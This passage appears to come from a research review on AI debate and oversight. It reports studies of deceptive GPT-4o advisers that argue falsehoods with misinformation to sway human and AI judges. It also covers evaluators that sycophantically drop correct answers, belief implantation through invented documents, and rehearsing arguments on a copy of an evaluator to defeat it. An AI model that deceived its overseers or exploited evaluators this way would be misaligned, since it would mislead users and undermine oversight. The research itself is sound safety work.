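Students can be 95% confident in an answer whether or not they have a reason for it. In the third experiment, for example, 58 of the 420 students were surest that the universe contains more atoms than there are possible arrangements of a chessboard. Hardly anyone can estimate both numbers, so most of these students probably relied on intuition or on something they had once read. Another 47 were surest about a jar of sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and is full on day 10. Anyone can work out that it is half full on day 9 by going back one day.

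When Jones and colleagues assigned the AI adviser the wrong answer about the sourdough, it conceded in 54% of conversations. It never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. False arguments may fail more easily when listeners can see for themselves why the arguments are wrong. But the adviser sometimes conceded in its first message, before anyone had objected, so part of the explanation is that some falsehoods are hard for a model to defend.

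There is some evidence that confidence partly reflected having reasons for an answer. It protected correct answers more than wrong ones, which mere stubbornness would not explain. Being right also helped the adviser only in conversations, where students had arguments to judge. Among students in the third experiment who received no feedback, the adviser won 81% of its early conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints succeeded 25% of the time when they were right and 32% when they were wrong.

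The adviser may have argued better for the truth, since the model would usually have given the correct answer anyway. The adviser's concessions don't explain why the truth advantage grew with confidence, because the pattern became slightly stronger when Jones and colleagues removed the conversations in which it conceded.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were more confident and more often correct, but no harder to persuade. By contrast, an exploratory analysis in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice had more influence on people who rated their own expertise lower. The two studies used different tasks, and both relied on self-rated expertise. Only 3% of the ratings in Jones and colleagues' experiments were "advanced", so those experiments provide little evidence about real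 experts.

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, predicted resistance better than expertise did. The adviser's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower among people one standard deviation higher on this trait. This agrees with Haugtvedt and Petty's 1992 finding, but the effect is small next to the 46-point difference that the adviser's track record made with feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking may be less willing to work through a dense counterargument. People who enjoy it can still lack the facts they need to rebut one.

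Everyday experience may not fully protect people from persuasive AI arguments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. People's ratings shifted when they read AI-written reasons for or against an answer. Changing a rating is a smaller step than giving up an answer, but the shift suggests that a fluent argument can sway people even when they have their own experience to rely on.

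None of these studies directly measured whether people had taken their correct beliefs on trust. Jones and colleagues asked students to explain their answers only after the conversation, when the adviser had already influenced what they might say. Liu and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy, and Costello and colleagues chose people who had not made up their minds.

Some questions in *Just the Facts* come closer. Before the conversation, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people whether they had heard many arguments against their belief and whether they had discussed it with someone who disagreed. They were studying conspiracy beliefs, but researchers could ask the same questions about correct answers. They would also need to ask how people would answer those arguments, since someone may have heard an objection many times without learning how to answer it.

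## Human judges with mainstream and skeptical views, tested with AI advisers

Rahman and colleagues also didn't ask their judges how they would answer objections. But they had the same AI model argue with both people who accept a scientific consensus and people who reject it, so their study is the most direct test of whether contrarians are harder to mislead. They presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

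### The judges, the claims and the adviser

The researchers surveyed 650 American adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, then kept the 68 who had worked most carefully. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were skeptical. People who write careful survey answers may not be typical of either group, and the results may not apply to skeptics who refuse to engage with the question.

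The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened the collection for claims that a non-expert could plausibly get wrong and where prior beliefs might affect judgment, and the researchers picked the final 121 by hand. Some touch on public disputes, such as the claim about hydroxychloroquine, but others have little to do with them, such as the claim that flight allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses.

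GPT-4o also played the adviser. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and its instructions put winning ahead of honesty. Judges couldn't open the sources it cited. They had to write a reply in each of the three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. After discarding incomplete or rushed work, the researchers had 448 consultancy sessions, or between six and seven per judge.

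### What a single adviser did to each group

Mainstream judges were right in 63.4% of sessions before the adviser spoke and about 56% afterwards, while skeptical judges improved from 59.3% to 64.3%.

Both starting figures are low for questions with two possible answers. If judges had either known an answer or guessed at random, mainstream judges would have known about 27% of the answers and skeptics about 19%, and more than half of each group's correct answers would have been lucky guesses. This model is crude because it ignores misinformed judges. Still, accepting vaccines and masks evidently did little to help judges assess particular claims, and some of the correct answers they later gave up may never have been firm beliefs.

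The adviser had an even chance of being assigned the true answer, and its position sometimes matched the judge's. These counts are converted from the percentages Rahman and colleagues give for each combination.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Mainstream sessions that ended correct | Skeptical sessions that ended correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreed with the judge | 62 of 68 (91%) | 59 of 67 (88%) |
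| Correct | Argued for the wrong answer | 30 of 76 (39%) | 39 of 64 (61%) |
| Wrong | Argued for the correct answer | 31 of 40 (78%) | 31 of 43 (72%) |
| Wrong | Agreed with the judge | 4 of 43 (9%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| All sessions | | 127 of 227 (56%) | 142 of 221 (64%) |

When the adviser argued against a correct answer, skeptics gave it up less often (25 of 64 sessions) than mainstream judges did (46 of 76). When the adviser argued against a wrong answer, the two groups accepted the correction about equally often.

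Rahman and colleagues don't report discernment, but these counts are enough to calculate it. When the adviser opposed them, mainstream judges accepted its answer 77.5% of the time when it was right and 60.5% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 17 percentage points. For skeptics, the difference was 33 points (72.1% and 39.1%).

Signal detection theory offers a measure that doesn't depend on how readily a judge gives in. It is called *d*′ (d-prime), and it is the distance, in standard deviations, between how convincing true and false arguments seem to a judge. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, *z*, and subtracts:

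- Mainstream judges: *z*(0.775) − *z*(0.605) = 0.76 − 0.27 = 0.49
- Skeptical judges: *z*(0.721) − *z*(0.391) = 0.59 + 0.28 = 0.86

A judge who can't tell true arguments from false ones has a *d*′ of zero. The mainstream judges' *d*′ of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen true argument would seem more convincing to them than a randomly chosen false one about 64% of the time. For skeptics the figure is about 73%. Neither group was good at telling true arguments from false ones. Mainstream judges were also more willing to give in, accepting the adviser's answer in 66% of the sessions where it opposed them, compared with 52% for skeptics.

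Even when the adviser defended the judge's answer, skeptics abandoned it in 21 of 114 sessions, and mainstream judges in only 10 of 111. Most of the skeptics' changes in these sessions were toward the correct answer. Skeptics finished the consultancy sessions with 11 more correct answers than they started with, and 5 of those 11 came from sessions where the adviser had agreed with them. The skeptics who abandoned an answer the adviser defended may have noticed how weak the case for it sounded, or may have backed away because an AI system endorsed it.

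### Better judgment or more distrust

If the skeptics resisted false arguments only because they distrusted advisers or were overconfident, they should also have rejected true arguments more often. They rejected true arguments only slightly more often, so their resistance looks more like the effect of practice in judging arguments.

The sample is too small to show whether skeptics had better discernment than mainstream judges. If skeptics had the same discernment and were simply harder to convince, they would have accepted a correct adviser's answer in about 25 of 43 sessions. They accepted it in 31, and a difference of six sessions could easily be luck. The difference in *d*′ is about 0.4, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 even if we treat every session as independent.

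Group loyalty could also produce the pattern, depending on the claims. Homemade cloth masks do block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, so a person who thinks masks are useless has a motive to keep the correct answer on that claim. On the claim about hydroxychloroquine, which is false, mainstream judges have that motive. The counts above combine both kinds of claim. If skeptics kept their correct answers mainly on claims like the one about cloth masks, their advantage would come from loyalty rather than better judgment.

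The advisers seem to have argued in similar ways with the two groups. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in each session. When the adviser was defending a falsehood, both models detected an appeal to conflicting evidence in 48% of sessions with mainstream judges and 43% with skeptics. Flattery, personal stories and other emotional tactics were rare with both groups.

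### How much the difference can bear

Rahman and colleagues tested the gap in final accuracy with a regression that accounts for differences in judges' skill, politics and experience with AI. After consultancy, mainstream judges had 0.70 times the skeptics' odds of being right. If skeptics are right 64% of the time, mainstream judges are right about 56% of the time. But the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.42 to 1.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of 43% to 66% for mainstream judges.

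Adjusting for politics may have hidden part of a real difference, since politics and beliefs about COVID-19 are closely connected in the United States. Final accuracy is also a crude measure here, because it includes the many sessions in which the adviser agreed with the judge.

The gap in harmful reversals under attack is larger, at 21 percentage points. If all 140 of those sessions were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But they weren't independent, because each judge took part in several. If, for example, five especially compliant mainstream judges each gave up four correct answers and kept none, the rest of the mainstream group would have 26 reversals in 56 sessions, or 46%, which is close to the skeptics' 39%. Choosing the largest gap in a table after seeing the results also makes it look more impressive than it is.

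By chance, mainstream judges met a wrong adviser slightly more often than skeptics did, in 119 of 227 sessions compared with 111 of 221. Correcting for this reduces the gap in final accuracy only from about 8 points to 7. Judges also didn't all see the same claims, which is harder to correct for. GPT-4o matched claims to the survey questions, and each judge received at most 15, so one group may have received more claims on which a falsehood is easy to defend.

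Given all the evidence, these mainstream judges were probably easier to talk out of correct answers. The evidence is much weaker for people with mainstream views in general, and a repeat of the study with several hundred judges could well find a difference half as large.

### Whether the mainstream judges held their views on trust

Even a reliable difference between the groups wouldn't show that shallow beliefs caused it. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before hearing from the adviser, but nobody asked them for their reasons. A mainstream judge might have been a nurse who had read the trials, or someone who hadn't thought about the matter since getting vaccinated.

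Researchers could get some information about this from the written replies by grading whether each judge's first reply raised a relevant objection, then checking whether judges who raised one kept more of their correct answers. The adviser had already made its opening argument by then, which could have influenced the reply. The measure also might not predict much, since the judge in the session about air conditioning and droplets raised a good objection and still gave up the correct answer.

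Mainstream judges may instead have put too much trust in the adviser's references, which they couldn't open and which could include misinformation. Repeating the experiment without citations would help separate the two explanations. If mainstream judges then kept as many correct answers as skeptics, their trust in references would be the more likely cause. If they still lost more, the more likely cause would be that they had no replies to the adviser's arguments.

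### Reversals by initial confidence

Rahman and colleagues also divided the sessions by judges' initial confidence, this time combining both groups. The percentages below cover all consultancy sessions, including those in which the adviser agreed with the judge, so they are lower than the rates for sessions in which the adviser argued against the judge. The initial accuracy figures are derived from the other columns.

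| Initial confidence | Correct at the start | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | about 49% | 40.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| Moderate (40–70) | about 55% | 35.6% | 46.5% | 56.3% |
| Strong (70–100) | about 68% | 26.7% | 41.9% | 63.4% |

More confident judges changed both correct and wrong answers less often. Confidence protected correct answers somewhat more than wrong ones, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, yet only the most confident judges lost accuracy overall. They corrected wrong answers about 1.6 times as readily as they gave up correct ones, but because 68% of their initial answers were correct, they needed a ratio of more than 2.1 to avoid losing accuracy. The least confident judges were initially right only about half the time, so even mediocre judgment about which answers to change improved their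 accuracy.

These figures can't show whether overconfidence explains the skeptics' resistance. Testing that would require comparing mainstream and skeptical judges who were equally confident in the same correct answer.

Consultancy also made judges' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Judges' scores rose from 0.266 before consultancy to 0.335 after it. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident in it on average.

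### Adding a second adviser

In the debate sessions, which again numbered 448, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question either one. The last three rows of the table are calculations from the published results.

| | Mainstream, one adviser | Mainstream, debate | Skeptical, one adviser | Skeptical, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
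| Correct at the end | 55.9% | 71.1% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Sessions with a harmful reversal | 22.9% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Sessions with a beneficial reversal | 15.4% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Correct answers given up | 36% | 13% | 25% | 17% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 42% | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Discernment (points) | 6 | 30 | 24 | 29 |

Debate cut harmful reversals among mainstream judges from 22.9% of sessions to 8.6% but hardly changed the share of their mistakes that they corrected. Their discernment rose from 6 points to 30. (The consultancy figures for discernment are lower than the earlier 17 and 33 because they include sessions where the adviser agreed with the judge.) Skeptics gained much less, and the two groups ended up nearly equal. In the regression for debate, mainstream judges had 1.10 times the skeptics' odds of being right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.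 Debate's larger benefit for mainstream judges was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

For the other format, Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges from the consultancy sessions, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping the weakest judges, and the judges who returned had also gained practice.

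Selection is unlikely to explain the whole drop in harmful reversals. If about half of the 17 judges who left were mainstream, these mainstream judges would have completed around 57 consultancy sessions and started with the correct answer in about 36 of them. For the remaining mainstream judges to have had a harmful reversal rate of only 8.6% in consultancy, those who left would have needed about 37 harmful reversals, which is more than the number of sessions they started with the correct answer.

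Debate may help because the second adviser gives the judge replies to the first adviser's arguments, which would fit the idea that mainstream judges had few of their own. But a second adviser also shows the judge that the claim is open to dispute, which might be enough to stop the judge from deferring to the first. To separate these effects, researchers could test a second adviser that disagrees without giving reasons.

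*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helped AI judges on code and logic problems mostly by making them stop accepting wrong answers, and that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The benefit depended on whether judges treated the criticism as a reason to check the answer or as testimony from an authority. If human judges are similar, a second adviser would do little for a judge who just defers to whichever adviser sounds more expert.

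### When one adviser is better than two

In debate, a second adviser defends the judge's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Mainstream judges corrected 78% of their wrong answers when a lone adviser argued against those answers, but only 43% in debate. Debate still did better overall because the lone adviser was wrong about half the time.

Consultancy could outperform debate if the adviser were usually right. Mainstream judges finished with the correct answer in 86% of sessions with a truthful adviser and 29% with a deceptive one. If those rates held for an adviser that was right more often, consultancy would overtake debate once the adviser was right about 74% of the time. But people would probably trust an adviser more as its record improved, as Jones and colleagues' students did, which would make its rare falsehoods more damaging than this calculation assumes.

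In the version of the study presented at NeurIPS, human judges also assessed claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably smaller for climate change.

That overall result doesn't show whether mainstream judges were again easier to mislead than skeptics. Testing this requires an adviser that is often wrong. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, for example, it would argue for a false answer in only 20 of every 200 consultancy sessions, and in some of those the judge would already believe the false answer. Assigning the adviser's answer at random, as in the COVID-19 sessions, produces far more sessions in which the adviser argues for a false answer.

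### Earlier debate experiments

Human judges also did better with debate in earlier experiments, although those judges had no prior beliefs to defend. Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on similar reading questions, and human judges were right 88% of the time.

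Results with AI judges are less favorable to debate. Elasky and Nakasako had stronger models debate coding and reasoning problems before weaker ones, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong, and when they were, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. Both debaters can't be wrong when a claim is either true or false and each side has an adviser, but many questions developers need evaluators for have more than two possible answers.

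## AI models as evaluators that give up correct answers

AI models now do much of the evaluating that people used to do, including judging debates and grading other models' answers. A model may answer a question correctly but abandon that answer when someone argues against it. Researchers began testing this systematically in 2023.

### Early tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) started with problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT played a user with a wrong solution, and the two tried to agree on the right answer. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model would struggle to defend its answer if it had merely recombined solutions to similar problems. They ran each discussion twice, changing who spoke first, and counted a failure if ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer either time.

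ChatGPT failed to defend its correct answers on 41.6% of math problems, 79.2% of logic problems and 22.8% of the questions in one test of common sense. To estimate its confidence, Wang and colleagues had it solve each problem nine times. Even when all nine solutions to a math problem were correct, it failed to defend the answer 35.1% of the time. Confidence protected ChatGPT's correct answers much less than it protected those of the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

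These failures depend on who speaks first as well as on understanding. ChatGPT gave up 36.0% of its correct math answers when it spoke first and 12.3% when the user did, although it understood the problems equally well in both cases. But on logic problems, it did worse when the user spoke first.

In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to talk five models out of simple facts, such as that Jonah was the man swallowed by a whale in the Bible. In one message, they argued that it was Noah, claiming that the only whale big enough to swallow a man had died out before Jonah's time. After up to four turns of persuasion, GPT-4 had given up 20.7% of its correct answers, ChatGPT 50.1% and Llama-2-7B 78.2%. Messages that imitated logical argument were usually the most effective, and emotional ones never were.

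A model may say it agrees just to please the user. Xu and colleagues therefore ignored its replies and asked the original question again after each turn, without adding this check to the conversation history. But the persuader's messages were still in the model's context, so it could have been trying to please the user in the check too.

### Training models to resist

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) applied a similar method to six later models, none of them among the most capable available. The smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, kept only 4.3% of its answers to general-knowledge questions, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first persuasive message. GPT-4o-mini kept 84.0% of its general-knowledge answers but only 42.9% of its medical ones. All six models did worse on medicine, so a model checking claims about hydroxychloroquine might be easiest to persuade on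 the subject where its job requires it to hold firm.

Larger models weren't always more resistant. Across general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, Qwen 2.5-7B kept an average of 49.3% of its answers, while Qwen 2.5-72B, which is ten times as large, kept 32.5%.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence with each answer, because research on people suggests that expressing an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it. But the models' resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points, although Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general knowledge. Asking an AI evaluator for its confidence may therefore change how easily it gives up a correct answer.

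Finally, they trained each model on 400 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer, teaching it to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the answer. They compared this with only instructing the model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments".

| Model | Answers kept without help | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
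| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction helped both Llama models more than the training did, and it helped GPT-4o-mini nearly as much. But every argument was meant to mislead, as in McGuire's inoculation experiments, so a model that had learned to reject all arguments would have scored 100%.

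### Judging between two advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models as judges in legal disputes. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges (various models, some with different amounts of reasoning) decided who should win.

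Such cases have no agreed answer, so Suttle and Lillis couldn't count harmful reversals. They measured how often one advocate beat another when each was equally likely to represent either side. If the judge's verdicts didn't depend on who wrote the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time.

They then reversed the order of the arguments to see whether the verdict changed. In another test, each judge decided a case without any arguments, then received a single argument for the opposite verdict. They ran this test both with and without showing the judge its earlier answer.

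| Judge | Best advocate beat the worst | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Gave way to one argument, earlier answer hidden | Gave way to one argument, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, longer reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
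| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano looks the hardest to sway in the first column, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones in two-sided cases. Reversing the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts, when a judge tossing a coin would change about half. It also gave in to most one-sided arguments.

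Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the opposing argument five times as often when the conversation included its own earlier answer, although the facts and the argument were the same. The model's knowledge of the law didn't change either, so it can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A developer could therefore make an evaluator much easier to argue out of its answer just by presenting an objection as the user's reply.

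The AI judges' preferences only partly matched those of people with legal training. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

### Too sure at first, then too easily shaken

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two opposite biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less willing to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it.

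Suppose a model is 75% sure of an answer and consults an adviser who is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Under Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to 87.5% and disagreement should lower it to about 56%, so it should keep its answer either way. A model that overreacts to disagreement may fall below 50% after hearing from this one adviser and switch, which is harmful if its first answer was correct.

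Kumaran and colleagues could separate these biases because they could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first answer. Experimenters can't do this with people, who usually remember what they have just said.

### Testing how deeply a model believes something

Models can usually give reasons for an answer when asked, so the number of reasons is a poor measure of how firmly they hold it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed other tests of what they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested in three ways how deeply it believed them.

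- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps the fact after a warning that its training included something false, or after a four-turn debate with another model.
- **Internal representation:** whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. Slocum and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones.

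A model that only recites a fact should fail at least one of these tests. They compared three ways of implanting the facts.

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive instructions in the prompt | Mostly passed | Often failed | Passed a standard probe but failed a stricter one |
| Editing the model's stored associations directly | Mostly failed | Failed | Mostly failed |
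| Training on thousands of invented documents that assume the fact | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Passed the standard probe, and the stricter one for the most plausible facts |

Even the training on documents worked poorly for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

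The results from the prompted models show that a model can use a fact competently and still give it up under attack. An evaluator could therefore apply a correct rule in hundreds of routine cases and drop it when an adviser objects. But deeply held beliefs can also be false. The document-trained models defended falsehoods, and asking one model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer hardly weakened its false beliefs.

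This definition of depth includes robustness, so researchers who want to predict which evaluators will keep correct answers would have to measure generality or internal representation first, then test resistance to argument separately.

Developers may also spoil such a test by training models to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new facts in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. But its beliefs held up less well under pushback than those of models trained separately on documents about each fact.

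Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. After this training, it matched the separately trained models on some tests. They warn that the improved scores are harder to trust because the reward closely matched what they were measuring. Training evaluators to pass a test of resistance to persuasion could raise their scores in the same misleading way.

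### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic beliefs of the people in their human study, and had it judge COVID-19 claims as those people. In debates, these persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time when the advisers knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

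This doesn't show that the persona-based judges were harder to mislead, because final accuracy doesn't measure how many correct answers they gave up, and every debate included an adviser defending the truth. When a single adviser defended a falsehood, GPT-4o without a persona became much less accurate, as did Qwen 2.5-7B.

The personas were also poor substitutes for the people they imitated. In debates, they gave the same verdict as the human judges 66.1% of the time, compared with about 61% expected for two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. Their results therefore can't show which people an adviser would mislead.

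### Where the comparison with people fails

AI models can give up answers that they can defend at length, whereas the woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim might give up hers because she has few reasons for it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on five basic facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. The models readily gave evidence for the facts. The user offered no evidence against them, only appeals to friendship and general doubts about whether a model can know anything.

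All eight models tested in October 2025 eventually gave up correct answers. Their successors, tested in February 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these newer models resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier ones, but still gave up correct answers in response to philosophical arguments. They typically conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied this to the fact in question, and finally withdrew their answer.

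Sokol and colleagues ran each 20-turn conversation five times and recorded a failure at any turn where the model gave way in even one run. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. Because this standard is strict, the results show that even the newer models could fail, but not how often they would. Anthropic has since trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data designed to reduce sycophancy when users push back, so later models may do better.

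When they gave way, none of the models kept the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. They behaved like Ann, who accepts every argument she can't rebut. A person who can't refute a skeptical philosopher usually still believes that the Earth is round, as Hardwig and Alexander would recommend. But Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the same conversations, so they can't say how much better people would do.

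An adviser can also make more attempts to persuade a model than a person, because a person remembers a failed attempt and may become suspicious, while a model can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one. Sokol and colleagues found that the same line of argument worked repeatedly across models and runs. An adviser with access to a copy of an AI evaluator could therefore try arguments on the copy until one worked, then use it on the evaluator itself.

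## Choosing overseers

In Rahman and colleagues' study, a lone AI adviser talked skeptical judges out of fewer correct answers than it did mainstream judges, but the skeptics also rejected slightly more of the adviser's true answers. A developer might prefer to hire skeptics because they are harder to talk out of correct answers, but which group would be more accurate at work depends on how often the AI system is right.

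### How the AI system's accuracy changes the comparison

Rahman and colleagues did not work out how their judges would do with an adviser that was right more than half the time, but their counts allow a rough calculation. When the adviser was right, mainstream judges finished with the correct answer in 93 of 108 sessions (86%) and skeptics in 90 of 110 (82%). When it was wrong, mainstream judges did so in 34 of 119 sessions (29%) and skeptics in 52 of 111 (47%). If the adviser is right a share *r* of the time, each group's expected accuracy is:

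- Mainstream judges: 0.86*r* + 0.29(1 − *r*)
- Skeptical judges: 0.82*r* + 0.47(1 − *r*)

The two are equal when *r* is about 81%.

| How often the AI is right | Mainstream judges correct | Skeptical judges correct | Someone who accepts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| 81% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| 99% | 86% | 81% | 99% |

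Overall accuracy is the wrong way to choose an overseer whose job is to catch rare errors. Most developers would expect a current system to be right more than 81% of the time on ordinary questions, which seems to favor mainstream judges. But when the system is right that often, both groups are less accurate than someone who approves everything without reading it and so catches no errors. The developer should look mainly at how often a candidate rejects wrong answers, and limit how many correct ones they may reject.

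Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. At these rates, a mainstream judge would catch 14 of the errors and reject 132 correct answers, while a skeptic would catch 23 and reject 173. The skeptic catches 9 more errors but rejects 41 more correct answers, so the skeptic is the better choice only if missing an error does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. It probably does if the error is a dangerous drug dose, but not if it is a wrong date in a film review.

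The estimates are too rough to decide which group to hire. If every session is treated as independent, the 18-point gap between the groups when the adviser was wrong has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the 4-point gap when it was right has a margin of about 10. The true uncertainty is larger, because each judge took part in several sessions. If skeptics are as good as mainstream judges when the adviser is right, they do better overall at every level of adviser accuracy below 100%. If they are 14 points worse, mainstream judges overtake them once the adviser's accuracy passes 57%. The calculation also assumes that people treat a reliable adviser as they treat an unreliable one, although the students in Jones and colleagues' study trusted an adviser more after it had been right.

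### Why opinions are a poor guide

Contrarians tend to start out wrong on the subjects where they reject the consensus. Carro and colleagues used this tendency in their test, writing claims about ten little-known technologies so that a person with a false general belief would probably accept a false specific claim too. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. A vaccine skeptic who checks medical answers would make the same kind of error, and a model trained on the skeptic's verdicts could learn it.

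A developer could avoid assigning contrarians to the subjects on which they hold contrarian views, but would then have little reason to prefer them as overseers. Rahman and colleagues' results don't show whether a person who doubts COVID-19 vaccines would resist a false argument about software.

Opinions also reveal little about the reasons behind them. A survey of beliefs groups a skeptic who found real weaknesses in the vaccine trials with one who distrusts anything a health agency publishes. And once applicants learn that a company prefers skeptics, they can claim to be skeptical.

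### The search for good judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed looking for people unusually good at judging debates, whom they called "superjudges". They took the idea from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more.

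Irving and Askell suspected that there is a threshold of judging ability above which a debate would correct a judge's mistakes, because the judge can follow an honest debater's explanation of them. Below it, the debate would make the mistakes worse, because a dishonest debater could exploit them. They didn't know which side of the threshold most people are on, and acknowledged that this might differ from question to question.

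Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. Each comparison can go wrong. For example, if most judges fall for the same argument, a test of agreement would reject the one person who saw through it. They warned that any such filter could bias the choice of judges, and that researchers would need questions with known answers to test whether it works.

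Their own informal trials showed how a judge can fail for a trivial reason. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, which solved the problem.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 that looked for ways non-experts could get correct answers from experts. The UK AI Security Institute reports that OpenAI's human studies of debate showed dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Choosing judges carefully may not help much against such arguments.

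UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists many open questions about human judges. One is whether developers should give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Another is how auditors can stay attentive when almost everything they check is fine. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments matter at every stage of training but that researchers have studied them remarkably little.

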